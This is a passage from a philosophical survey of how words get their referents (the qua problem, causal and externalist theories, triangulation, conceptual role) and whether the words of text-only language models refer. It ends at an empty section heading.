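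The same difficulty arises for philosophers who don't share Quine's behaviourism. According to causal theories of reference, which Kripke and others developed in the 1970s, a word gets its referent when someone names a thing they are perceiving, and other people then pick the word up. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, surveys attempts to explain exactly what the first speaker named. In the philosopher Michael Devitt's example, someone names a cat "Nana" after seeing perhaps only her face round a corner, yet the name belongs to the whole animal for her whole life. Similarly, someone who introduces the word "horse" on meeting a horse has also met a mammal, a vertebrate and perhaps a pet. In 1983 Kim Sterelny named this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the theory has to explain what makes it true that the speaker named the animal as a horse and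 not as a mammal.

Devitt and Sterelny answered that the speaker must have some idea of what sort of thing is being named. The person who named the cat Nana must have thought of her, at some level, as an animal or a material object. Many things fit such a general description, and the speaker's contact with the cat determines which of them gets the name. Only the first speaker needs this idea. People who learn a name from others can use it to refer even if they are wrong about what sort of thing it names. For example, people who thought whales were fish still referred to whales.

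This hybrid comes close to Wittgenstein's view that a word's place must be prepared before pointing can define it, which creates a difficulty for causal theorists. They hoped to explain how words come to be about things without assuming that thoughts are already about things. If naming a cat requires the thought "animal", they have to explain what makes that thought about animals. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, mentions another difficulty. The causal theory was attractive partly because it let people name things they are badly mistaken about, but requiring a description limits how mistaken they can be. Devitt himself came to wonder whether the qua problem belonged to psychology rather than philosophy.

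Other philosophers have tried to do without the description. Richard Miller proposed in 1992 that someone who meets a kangaroo can name the kind if the animal, because it is a kangaroo, gives them a reliable ability to recognise kangaroos. He argued that the speaker becomes disposed to think "kangaroo" when faced with kangaroos, but not when faced with marsupials or tourist attractions in general. Jutronić objects that the animal was both a kangaroo and a marsupial, and that Miller has not explained why its being a kangaroo shaped the ability and its being a marsupial did not.

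Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that there was never a problem to solve. If someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks, the acid's heat broke it, not its acidity. Causes have their effects through only some of their properties. So when Adam sees a strange creature in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", the word refers to elephants because the creature's being an elephant made him speak, not its being loud or grey.

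Papic tests this by asking what would have happened if the creature had lacked each property. Had it not been loud, Adam would presumably still have named it, so loudness was irrelevant. But he would not have named it had it been microscopic or on the other side of the globe. Size and position therefore pass the test, though nobody thinks that "elephant" refers to things of that size in that forest. Adam's intention to name something passes too. The beaker's breaking can have several causes, including the thickness of the glass, but a word for a kind needs one referent. It isn't even clear that being an elephant passes. If Adam had decided to name the next animal he saw, he would have given a mouse the same name. Without such a plan, he would probably still have given that name to a mammoth.

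Some philosophers have looked for the answer in the namer's brain. Penelope Maddy suggested in 1984 that groups of cells form as people learn to see. Someone who looks at triangles repeatedly develops cells that respond to the corners, and later a group that responds to the whole triangle. A person attending to a cat's colour is then in a different brain state from one attending to the cat, so there is a fact about which one each person named. Dan Ryder's 2004 theory addresses whether someone has named horses or mammals. He proposed that cells in the cortex adjust until they respond to features that occur together. Horses neigh and have manes and hooves, while animals in general share a looser set of features, such as moving by themselves. A cell represents horses if the features typical of horses shaped its responses. This takes many encounters, so the theory suits a child who has met several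 horses better than it suits Adam with his one elephant.

In a 2017 book, Karen Neander proposed that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the biological function of detecting by producing that state. The system has that function if evolution selected it for doing so. Sterelny had earlier applied the same idea to colour. Red light of a particular intensity causes Ana's experience of a red apple, but colour vision exists to keep track of surface colours, so her experience represents the apple's colour rather than the light's intensity. Devitt and Sterelny hoped to extend this to kinds, so that a speaker would name rabbits as rabbits because the speaker's perceptual state has the function of representing rabbits. Jutronić considers this the most promising direction.

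Neander holds that when a frog snaps at a fly, its perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving, not a fly or frog food. By the same reasoning, Tom's visual system may have the function of detecting solid objects and their shapes and colours, but evolution is unlikely to have selected it for detecting quinces. Function might then explain why he named a whole fruit and not the side facing him, but it would not explain why his word covers every quince and leaves out a pear that looks just like one. Neander limits her theory to perception, and calls the step from there to sophisticated human thought the "ramping-up problem".

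### What the learner brings

Ana also has to solve the qua problem, by working out what Tom has in mind. One reply to both Wittgenstein and Quine is that human beings start with expectations that rule out many possible meanings. hellog (2011), a Japanese blog on the history of English, lists some that psycholinguists have proposed in answer to "gavagai". A learner who hears a new word for a new thing takes it to name the whole thing, rather than a part of it or its colour. If familiar things are also in view, the learner attaches the new word to the unfamiliar one. Psychologists have since tested infants for expectations about objects.

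If infants do have these expectations, they can be ready for a word like "rabbit" without already having a language or being taught. Wittgenstein could accept this, since an expectation is one way to prepare a place for a new word. As he would predict, a child who expects words to name whole objects will be misled by "two" and "sepia" until they have some idea of counting and colours.

Quine's doubt is harder to remove. He could redescribe a child who expects whole objects as one who expects continuous series of stages, and adjust the rest of the description to fit. But then the doubt applies to anything anyone says about children, brains or rabbits, and pointing is no weaker in this respect than descriptions or causal connections, which leave the same choice open.

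In *Ostension*, Engelland (2014) counts as ostension any bodily movement, intended or not, that shows what a person is interested in. This includes glances and facial expressions as well as deliberate pointing. He sides with Augustine against Wittgenstein and argues that children learn their first words mostly by eavesdropping, which they can do because they perceive what other people are interested in without having to infer it. When a gesture is ambiguous, the child relies on a common human nature, which inclines us all to divide up the world in similar ways.

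Macarthur (2016), in a review of Engelland's *Ostension*, doubts that the book refutes Wittgenstein, who was criticising a theory of meaning that philosophers read into Augustine's story, not the story itself. He also doubts that natural inclinations can settle what a gesture means. Engelland's son called all liquids "milk", including water and urine. Engelland describes this as a success of a sort, since the boy had rightly understood that his parents were talking about a liquid. Macarthur replies that the boy didn't know what "milk" meant and needed correcting. The boy could evidently tell which thing his parents were interested in, but he didn't know how much else the word covered, and a shared interest in one cup of milk does not settle that.

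### Two speakers and a common cause

Quine matched the linguist's "Rabbit" with the speaker's "Gavagai" by comparing the stimulation of their nerve endings, but no two people share nerve endings. Donald Davidson, a philosopher much influenced by Quine, thought this was the wrong starting point. At a conference in 1986, as Quine recalls, Davidson proposed locating the stimulus in the outside world, at the nearest cause common to both people's behaviour, which would be the rabbit.

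Davidson's theory of triangulation builds on this. Suppose Ana and Tom are both looking at a quince. A chain of causes leads to Ana's saying "quince", from the sun through the tree, the fruit and the light to her retina, and it is not obvious which link the word is about. Another chain leads to Tom's saying it. Each of them reacts to the fruit and to the other's reaction. Davidson argued that they are talking about the fruit because that is where their two chains meet. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes this from Davidson's more ambitious use of the same idea to argue that only creatures who communicate can have the concept of objective truth.

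James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes a passage in which Davidson compared the idea to ostensive learning, with one difference. The exchange itself gives words their content, so the learner does not grasp a meaning that was already there. In Tom's lesson, the word "quince" had a referent beforehand, and Ana had to find out what it was. Davidson was asking what must happen for any words to have content at all. Verheggen (2018) argues in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* that Davidson was an externalist about meaning on both physical and social grounds.

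Quine declined the proposal. He wanted to trace how evidence gets from the senses to science, so he kept the stimulus at the nerve endings, and he found the idea of a shared situation too vague. But he gave up trying to match one person's stimulations with another's and relied instead on empathy, by which he meant the ability to see how a scene looks from where someone else is standing. A parent uses it to judge whether a child has said "rabbit" at the right moment.

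Triangulation helps settle how far out along the chain the referent lies, but it does not help much with "gavagai". Two lines of sight that meet at a rabbit also meet at a rabbit stage, and if both people are looking at the ear, they meet at an undetached rabbit part. Triangulation also does not explain why "quince" covers the next quince and not the next pear. For that, Ana and Tom must treat the same things as similar, and whatever makes them do so exists before they triangulate.

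### Whether pointing is needed at all

These arguments all concern whether pointing, or any contact with an example, is enough to give a word its referent. It isn't enough on its own, and Quine's and Wittgenstein's critics mostly agree, since they add expectations, perceptual functions or a second speaker. The dictionary argument depends on a different claim, that learners need some contact of this kind. Contact can be necessary without being sufficient, so Harnad can accept every example in this debate and keep his conclusion.

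Wittgenstein did not argue that pointing is necessary. He wrote that it would be an important part of training children in the builders' language because that is how human beings are, not because we couldn't imagine it otherwise. He also allowed that someone might learn the rules of chess without ever seeing a piece. Such a person could follow a game in a newspaper and explain why white should have castled. They would already know the king's role, so seeing one would teach them only its shape.

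A text-only model resembles this player in some ways. It has learned from a great deal of text what sort of word "quince" is, whereas an infant who sees a quince has the example but does not yet know what sort of word goes with it. But the rules of chess settle what makes a piece the king, whatever its shape, and no rule makes something a quince, so the comparison does not show that the model lacks very little. The builders' language also differs from chess. Someone who had read every call the builder ever made would know which calls tend to follow which, but might never have learned that "slab" is a signal to bring a stone.

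## The case that speakers inherit reference from one another

Ana's brother could ask about quinces after hearing the word once on the phone. Externalists about reference say he could do this because of where he got the word. He got it from Ana, who got it from Tom, who got it from other English speakers, and its referent stayed the same each time.

### A naming, then a chain of speakers

According to an older view, descriptivism, a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke objected that people often have no such description, or have the wrong one. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, recalls two of his examples. Someone may know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which is true of many men. Someone else may believe only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, which he didn't. Each can still use the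 name to refer to the right man.

Kripke's alternative is the causal theory, in which someone names a thing, as parents name a baby, and other speakers pass the name on. A man who picks up the name "Feynman" in the marketplace may forget who he heard it from and be unable to tell Feynman from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. He still refers to Feynman, because a chain of conversations leads from him back to Feynman.

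Kripke required that, at each link, the person who receives a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to my pet aardvark, I have introduced a new name. Much of the dispute about language models is over this condition.

The same account applies to kinds. Kripke imagined someone defining gold as the substance that those items over there, or almost all of them, are samples of. The person doesn't need to know what gold consists of, and "almost all" allows for a few items that aren't gold.

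Naming does not always involve pointing. In another of Kripke's examples, the astronomer Le Verrier introduced "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified it through a telescope. But his description relied on "planet" and "Uranus", words that people had already attached to things they had seen. If every naming worked by description, words would be defined only by other words, as in the Chinese dictionary. So somebody must have perceived something, though later speakers in the chain need not have. This picture does not solve the qua problem of what the first speaker named.

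### Surroundings and experts

Putnam reached a similar view in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, called XYZ. Before either planet had modern chemistry, an Earth speaker and their twin could have had the same beliefs and experiences when they said "water". Yet the Earth speaker was referring to H2O and the twin to XYZ.

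This example matters for the case that words need perception. If Ana had a twin there, the twin would have the same memories of rain and cold drinks, so nothing stored in Ana's mind could explain why her word refers to H2O. Its reference depends on which liquid she, or the people she learned from, had been dealing with.

Putnam also discussed people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam argued that it does because ordinary speakers defer to people who can tell the trees apart. Ana defers to Tom in this way when she accepts that the pear in his kitchen isn't a quince.

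### A name that moved

Gareth Evans argued in 1973 that Kripke's picture was incomplete. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He presumably meant to use it as they did, so he met Kripke's condition. The chain leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island.

Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that people associate with it. The source determines the reference even if the information is false, so this is not descriptivism. Once travellers had collected enough information about the island under the name "Madagascar", the island became the dominant source. Devitt gave a related explanation, in which people ground a name in its bearer each time they perceive the bearer and use the name. Later visitors grounded "Madagascar"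 in the island so often that Marco Polo's mistaken use of the name became correct.

Pointing plays a larger role in Devitt's account than in Kripke's. Tom did not create the word "quince", but each time he points to a quince and says the word, he helps keep the word referring to quinces. If English speakers all began pointing to pears instead, the word's referent would eventually change, whatever anyone intended.

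### Ants and a text message

A text-only model is part of these histories, because it learned from text written by people who used words to refer. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) starts with an example adapted from Putnam. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to leave tracks that spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Just then, you get a message with the same words from Luke, a student of logic.

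The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke first heard of Peano from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true.

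Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, not because he has knowledge or experience of Peano. If a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence, a sceptic will say that it has received only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories, because people had used them to refer. The model has no access to those histories, but neither does Luke, who is wrong about whom his word goes back to.

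They aim only to remove one argument against reference in language models, and they say they have no decisive argument for it. They leave open whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in the way Luke does, but they count the fact that chatbots converse much as people do as some evidence that it does. They also ask only whether the words refer, which is a separate question from whether the model itself refers to anything. Similarly, when someone mistakes Smith for Jones and calls him "Jones", the name refers to Jones, but whether the speaker was talking about Smith is a separate question.

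They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. Eventually he sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. They expect most people would say that he has joined our community and is referring to Peano.

Izzy wants to use words as others do but, unlike Ana's brother, never learned any by interacting with things. If he refers to Peano, a speaker can refer to something without such interaction. But Izzy also has a human brain and wants to get out, and a sceptic about language models can say that this is why we judge that he refers. The example supports the view that reference doesn't require ordinary perception, but it is less help in deciding whether reference requires a mind.

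### Why water and not oxygen?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, first objects that Mandelkern and Linzen leave out part of Kripke's theory. Kripke's chain consists of speakers who each intend to keep the reference they received, so a causal connection between uses of a name isn't enough. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss intentions as a possible reason for doubt, but they also write that a word's history is what grounds its reference. Ostertag calls this view "naïve externalism" and tries to show that it fails on its own terms.

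His argument depends on how explanations work. Suppose John develops paresis, a disease that affects about one in ten people with untreated syphilis. If we ask why John has it and José doesn't, "John had untreated syphilis" is a good answer if José did not. If both had untreated syphilis, that answer doesn't explain why only John developed paresis, even though syphilis was part of the cause. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between the cases.

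History does provide a difference between H2O and XYZ, because there was never any XYZ on Earth. But we can also ask why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever named or drank also contained oxygen. Ostertag tries several ways to make the answer more specific:

| Proposed reason that "water" refers to H2O | Does it rule out oxygen? |
|---|---|
| H2O was involved in the history of the word | No, oxygen was too |
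| The chain of uses leads back to H2O | No, it leads back to oxygen as well |
| We defer to chemists, who say "water" when H2O is present | No, oxygen is then present too |
| We defer to chemists, who in scientific exchanges say "water" only of pure H2O | Yes, but chemists don't use the word so strictly |

A chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath that keeps a reaction at a steady temperature will accept the ordinary mixture of isotopes. In a study where isotopes matter, the same request means something narrower. Ostertag adds that someone who defers only to the right scientific uses must single those uses out, and that a theory without beliefs or abilities can't explain how they do this.

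This is the qua problem in another form, and it is a serious objection to the claim that history alone grounds reference. It is a weaker objection to the claim about language models, because "water" did come to refer to H2O and not to oxygen, by whatever means. If Luke can inherit that reference without knowing how it was fixed, the question is whether a model can too. Ostertag accepts that a model's outputs can refer if models have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference. He doubts whether either condition holds, so his first objection matters more than his second.

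### Can a machine's design replace the intention?

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts that there is a condition on joining the chain and assumes that language models have no mental states. He argues that speakers don't need Kripke's intention to conform every time they use a name, because people say "Obama" without thinking about how others use it. Once a speaker has learned a name, it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. But when they first learn it, something must make their later use continue the earlier use, and in people the intention to conform does this.

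Kripke required speakers who inherit a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. This excludes cases such as someone deciding to call an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch argues that a language model's design excludes these cases without the intention, because engineers build models to apply words as people do in the training text, and a model can't decide to use a name for something else. The model should therefore also preserve reference. Koch extends this argument to words for natural kinds, such as "gold", and social kinds, such as "money", because people pass these on in the same way as names.

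Wheeler replies that a model doesn't take in sentences as sentences. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books uses Kant's writings as data, and whether Kant meant anything doesn't affect the count. Wheeler thinks training is like this on an enormous scale, so it doesn't make the model a link in the chain. He relies partly on what ChatGPT told him about its own workings, which is weak evidence because its answers depend on published descriptions, but his main point doesn't need it. However, unlike the person counting "and"s, a model goes on to produce new sentences about Kant's subjects. Wheeler himself holds that the model's names do refer, but he thinks this is because its designers meant it to produce true answers and succeeded.

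Mitchell Green objected that models and people do not use words "in just the same way", since people can describe a red beach ball in front of them and models can't. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that he was describing what engineers build models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that people need an intention to follow a practice because they are free to abandon it, whereas models continue the one in their training data.

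That last claim is too strong, because a model's words don't automatically keep the reference they had in training. If a user types "My aardvark's name is Napoleon. What should I feed him?", a current model will give advice about aardvarks, following the user's naming practice instead of the usual one. This helps Koch in one way, as the model is still continuing somebody's use of the name. But something must determine which of several practices a given output continues.

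### Externalism without the human parts

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that philosophers have built too many human features into their theories of meaning. Their main example is an imaginary system, SmartCredit, that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of past cases that human assessors had scored. Lucie can see only arithmetic inside the system, and she wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the system's causal history.

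They take an existing externalist theory and remove whatever is peculiar to people. Evans's theory relies on the information that a speaker associates with a name. With the speaker's beliefs removed, it becomes the principle that a system can denote the dominant causal source of information it received in training. Koch suggests that, for a language model, this information could be statistics about which words occur near the name. The principle doesn't require intention, so it avoids Ostertag's first objection.

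Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of the name in the training data, the principle implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to the principle as it stands, but the chatbot presumably got the name from the customer's file, which the bank put in its prompt. If we count the prompt as well as the training text, the source is the customer. Wheeler gives a similar example from his own life. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, but the bank's automatic messages to "SAMUEL" refer to one or the other, depending on whose bank account produced them.

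They also object that effects don't generally represent their causes, so a causal source can't be enough. Rhee makes a milder criticism. He accepts that models can inherit reference from text, but says this doesn't explain how a model brings together information relevant to Paris in France and leaves out information about Paris in Texas.

### Names that the model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the view that a model's words refer only as a photocopy's words do. If a loose page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even though no one intended to make a copy. But inheritance can't explain how a name refers when nobody has used it before.

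New sentences are harder, but Lederman and Mahowald think copying can explain them too. Imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Possibly no one has ever written this, but it is a meaningful, false sentence about Obama. A program that prints random words may also produce what looks like a sentence, but only by accident. They think language models are like the first program, because models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

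Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model would turn out the same if the people who wrote its training text had used the same sentences with different meanings. They conclude that the model is sensitive only to statistical patterns, not to intelligibility. This needn't trouble an externalist. Ana and her twin on Twin Earth would also be the same if their words had different referents, because, as Putnam argued, the difference can lie outside the speaker.

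Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and give facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who had a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably no one had used the name for him before, so the model can't have copied its reference.

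They consider four people whose intentions might supply the reference, and find a difficulty with each:

- **The people who gave feedback in fine-tuning.** They expect that a model without this training could do the task nearly as well.
- **The model's creators.** Two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A random process might produce the same prompt by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
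- **The reader.** This is the option they find most promising, but a reader could understand marks that the wind had made in sand equally well.

They argue that it is simpler to suppose the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who finds this view at all plausible should therefore count the names models invent as some evidence that models have intentions.

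The example is ambiguous because most of the clues also fit Saint-Just and Couthon, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and died on the same scaffold on the same day. The model may have settled on Robespierre, or it might have named Saint-Just if the user had asked at that point and run it again. Repeating the final question many times would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the answers varied, it would be hard to argue that the name had a definite referent before the model answered.

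### Is an intention to conform necessary, and could a model have one?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the most direct argument that intentions are necessary. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be saying so. Most people would judge that what she said is false. If that judgment is correct, her intention determined which of the two words spelled "bat" she was using, even though her listeners had good reason to think she was using the other.

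This shows that intentions can settle which word a speaker is using, but not that a word refers to nothing when no intention settles it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that when Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which sort it was about, the original speaker's intention determines which sort her remark is about. They also accept that a photocopy of a book has meaning. Koch can say that a model falls between these cases and Luke's, and that they share a reliable connection to people who did have the intention.

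As for whether models could have the intention, Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open but try to say how demanding it is. It can't require thinking about linguistic communities, because small children use words to refer without doing that. It could only be an implicit tendency to use a word for whatever the community uses it for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require only implicit intentions, but they think models lack even these. They give two main reasons:

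1. A model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever sort of bat the text is about.
2. Training adjusts a model only to predict tokens, so any intention it had would be an intention to predict the next token.

The first reason applies only to the numbers the model starts with. As the model processes a sentence, it changes these numbers according to the surrounding words, so "bat" is represented differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The second reason assumes that the products of a selection process can aim only at what the process selects for. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people intend to do many other things.

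Kripke's example of a pet aardvark named Napoleon offers a more direct test. A current model will use "Napoleon" for the user's pet, return to the emperor when the user asks about Waterloo, and accept correction if it confuses the two. Kripke required speakers to intend to keep a name's existing reference in order to separate exactly these uses. For an interpretationist, behaving this way across enough cases is most of what it takes to have that intention. Someone who thinks intending requires consciousness, or goals of one's own, will call the behavior imitation.

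A person can intend to use "quince" as others do without ever having encountered a quince, because the intention is about the word and the people who use it. A text-only model has encountered many words, but people only through their writing.

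## The case that role or function can do without the senses

An externalist explains how a model's "quince" can refer to quinces by tracing the word back through the people who wrote the training text. Other writers explain it by what is inside the system that uses the word. Some hold that a word gets its meaning from its conceptual role, its place in a network of inferences and associations with other words. Others hold that an internal state is about something if evolution or training gave it the function of carrying information about that thing. Neither view requires senses, but they imply opposite conclusions about some imaginable machines.

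### Stamps, forces and kings

Bender and Koller conclude that their octopus's messages have no meaning because it can't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this assumes words get their meaning from reference, when many words mean something without referring to anything. Nobody can point to justice or wit. There are no aphid-sized accordions, and perpetual motion machines are impossible, yet people understand both phrases. San Francisco has no king, but people who know the city can work out that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio.

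Harnad could explain most of these cases as he explained "zebra". Aphids and accordions exist, so someone who has grounded both words can combine them. "Justice" is harder for him, but the fact that it needs no referent doesn't show that "quince" needs none.

The example of postage stamps is stronger, because there are plenty of stamps to point to. Piantadosi and Hill ask us to imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, and stamps as big as a house for posting huge parcels. Intelligent ants might use a smell as a stamp. All of these would be stamps, though none looks like the ones we learned the word from. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter or parcel so that it will be delivered. When banks introduced credit cards, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" was already connected to "payment".

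They find the same pattern in physics. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and a student learns the three together. Most people who use the equation couldn't say what mass ultimately is, yet they still use the word meaningfully. This is a reason to doubt the second step of the dictionary argument, which assumed that a learner must understand some words before using them to understand others.

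Logical words are the clearest case. In a scheme by the logician Alonzo Church, TRUE is a rule that takes two things and returns the first, and FALSE is a rule that returns the second. AND takes two of these rules, *p* and *q*, and applies *p* to *q* and *p*, in that order. If *p* is TRUE, this returns *q*, so the result is TRUE only if *q* is. If *p* is FALSE, it returns *p*, which is FALSE. This is how "and" should behave, and on this view the rule needs nothing more to mean "and". Piantadosi and Hill suggest that neural networks could acquire concepts in a similar way, by adjusting until their internal states interact as the concepts do.

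Piantadosi and Hill think experiments should settle whether training on text brings this about, and they find the results so far promising. Text should contain the right evidence, since people's concepts helped to produce it. Similarly, physicists worked out a theory of gravity partly from the movements of the moon, which gravity produced. Piantadosi and Hill also mention a 1980 result in which researchers reconstructed the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of only one. They conclude that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell what it means, because nobody can tell from its training data or objective.

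The main difficulty is explaining what makes a sentence true. Suppose every book said that quinces are a kind of citrus fruit. Then "quince" would be linked to "citrus" in every reader's mind and in every model, and nothing in the network would show a mistake. The sentence would still be false, because quinces are not citrus fruit. Even the logic example has this problem. If we swap the names of the two rules, so that the one returning the first thing is called FALSE, the same operation becomes OR, since it now returns FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. The pattern of interactions fits both readings, so it doesn't settle which rule stands for truth.

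Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for "water" but not for "justice", much as colour is important for some concepts but not others. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like, but has other parts. They add that "water" had a meaning before anyone knew its chemical composition, and that the discovery enriched that meaning.

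This is a reasonable account of what the octopus knows, but it does not resolve the difficulty about truth. A connection between "quince" and actual quinces is not a relation among internal states, so if it is part of the word's role, the role is no longer only inside the system. They also say that someone with the right relations among concepts can work out the reference. That is plausible for stamps, treaties and money, which are what they are because of how people treat them, but less plausible for quinces or water, as the Twin Earth example suggests.

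### Patients who keep one ability and lose the other

Knowing how a word relates to other words and knowing which things it applies to may be separate abilities. Marconi (1995), in *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, called them inferential and referential competence. We use the first to infer from Felix being a cat that he is a mammal, and the second to fetch the hammer and leave the pliers. A person may be excellent at spotting primroses while knowing almost nothing about them, and a botanist may know a great deal about a tropical flower without being able to recognise it. Ana's brother could likewise become an expert on quinces over the phone and still be unable to recognise one.

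Brain damage can separate the two abilities much more sharply. Marconi, Manenti and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing*, collected cases from the medical literature, including these:

| Patient | Naming what they see | Matching words to pictures | Tasks with words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| JB | 45.5% | 70% with similar pictures, 100% with dissimilar ones | 100% on matching words to definitions and to related words |
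| ORL | 95–100% | 66%, with four pictures to choose from | 12% on word association |
| Patient with Alzheimer's disease | 100% | 98% | 79% and 67% on naming things from definitions (healthy people scored at least 87%) |

JB could match a word to its definition every time but often couldn't name the thing when he saw it. The patient with Alzheimer's disease had the opposite problem, which is rarer. Patients can also lose one part of referential competence and keep another. One patient, known as DT, named nine out of ten pictures, but when asked to point to one of two pictures, he named both and pointed at random.

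Marconi and colleagues also scanned volunteers' brains during these kinds of tasks. All the tasks engaged a large network in both halves of the brain. Tasks with words alone engaged additional areas in the left temporal lobe, and tasks with pictures engaged the right fusiform gyrus, in a region that helps process objects without words. A critical review, *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, also describes the patients' results as consistent with two independent systems.

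These cases have other explanations. JB may have had a single, intact store of knowledge about objects that he could not reliably reach through sight. The patient who could name pictures but struggled with definitions may have gone directly from seeing a thing to saying its name, without using what he or she knew about it.

Either way, these patients support the view that much of what people know about a word doesn't depend on being able to recognise its referent at the time. They don't show that anyone could acquire the inferential ability without perception, since all of them learned their words before they fell ill. Marconi's distinction concerns what a speaker can do with a word, not what the word refers to, and the patients still referred to things. If JB looked at a carrot and called it a parsnip, he made a mistake about a carrot, just as Putnam's speaker made a mistake about an elm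 when he called it a beech.

### Meaning with no links to the world

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, go further than Piantadosi and Hill by denying that meaning consists in links between words and things at all. In their view, words are instructions to the brain systems we use for thinking, planning and reasoning. Someone who hears that the previous emperor of Kansas is about to announce a new mixtape can follow the instructions and build a model of the situation without supposing that Kansas ever had an emperor. This is a form of internalism, the view that what words mean depends on what is inside the speaker.

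Baggio and Murphy were responding to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a language model's "Peano" refers to Peano because of the word's history. They grant that this kind of argument works for a narrow class of words, such as names, but they don't see how to extend it. "Democracy" and "love" have histories too, but these lead back to concepts instead of objects. "Here" refers to where the speaker is, and it's unclear where a language model is.

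Baggio and Murphy also take an example from the linguist Paul Pietroski in which John and James chase each other. John may chase James athletically but not skilfully, while James chases John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences describe one event, that event is both skilful and not skilful. They conclude that the contradiction comes from how people think about events, and that no event in the world matches both descriptions. But an externalist could say that there were two chases, one by each man, in the same place at the same time.

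Their reply to the example of the ants is that tracks in the sand and a text message from Luke give a reader the same data. We treat the message differently because we suspect that Luke meant something by it, though it could have come from a bug in the phone. This is right about how readers decide, but it doesn't show that how the marks were produced makes no difference. A perfect forgery and a genuine banknote also look the same, but only one is genuine, because of where it was printed.

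Baggio and Murphy recognize a difficulty about truth. If a model writes in a biography of Peano that he taught in Bologna, we want to be able to say that this is false, and not only that some readers interpret it in a way that makes it false. They propose giving up reference for models but keeping "aboutness", so that a model's text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. A summary of research on electrons is then about electrons, even though the model can't refer to them.

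This moves the question to the person. If a person's sentence about Peano is false only according to other people's internal models, it is hard to explain how everybody could be wrong together, as they once were about whales being fish. And to explain aboutness, Baggio and Murphy say that human language has a "rigid designator" for electrons, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. That looks like the link between word and thing that they wanted to do without. An internalist could answer that a sentence is true or false only when somebody uses it to make a judgement, but we would then need to know what makes it a judgement about electrons.

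Internalism alone doesn't show that language models' words have meaning, either. Baggio and Murphy think words are instructions to brain systems that models lack. Piantadosi and Hill also look for meaning inside the system, but think models have some of what matters for it. The two pairs disagree about whether relations among concepts are enough, or whether those relations must exist in something like a human mind.

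### What an internal state is for

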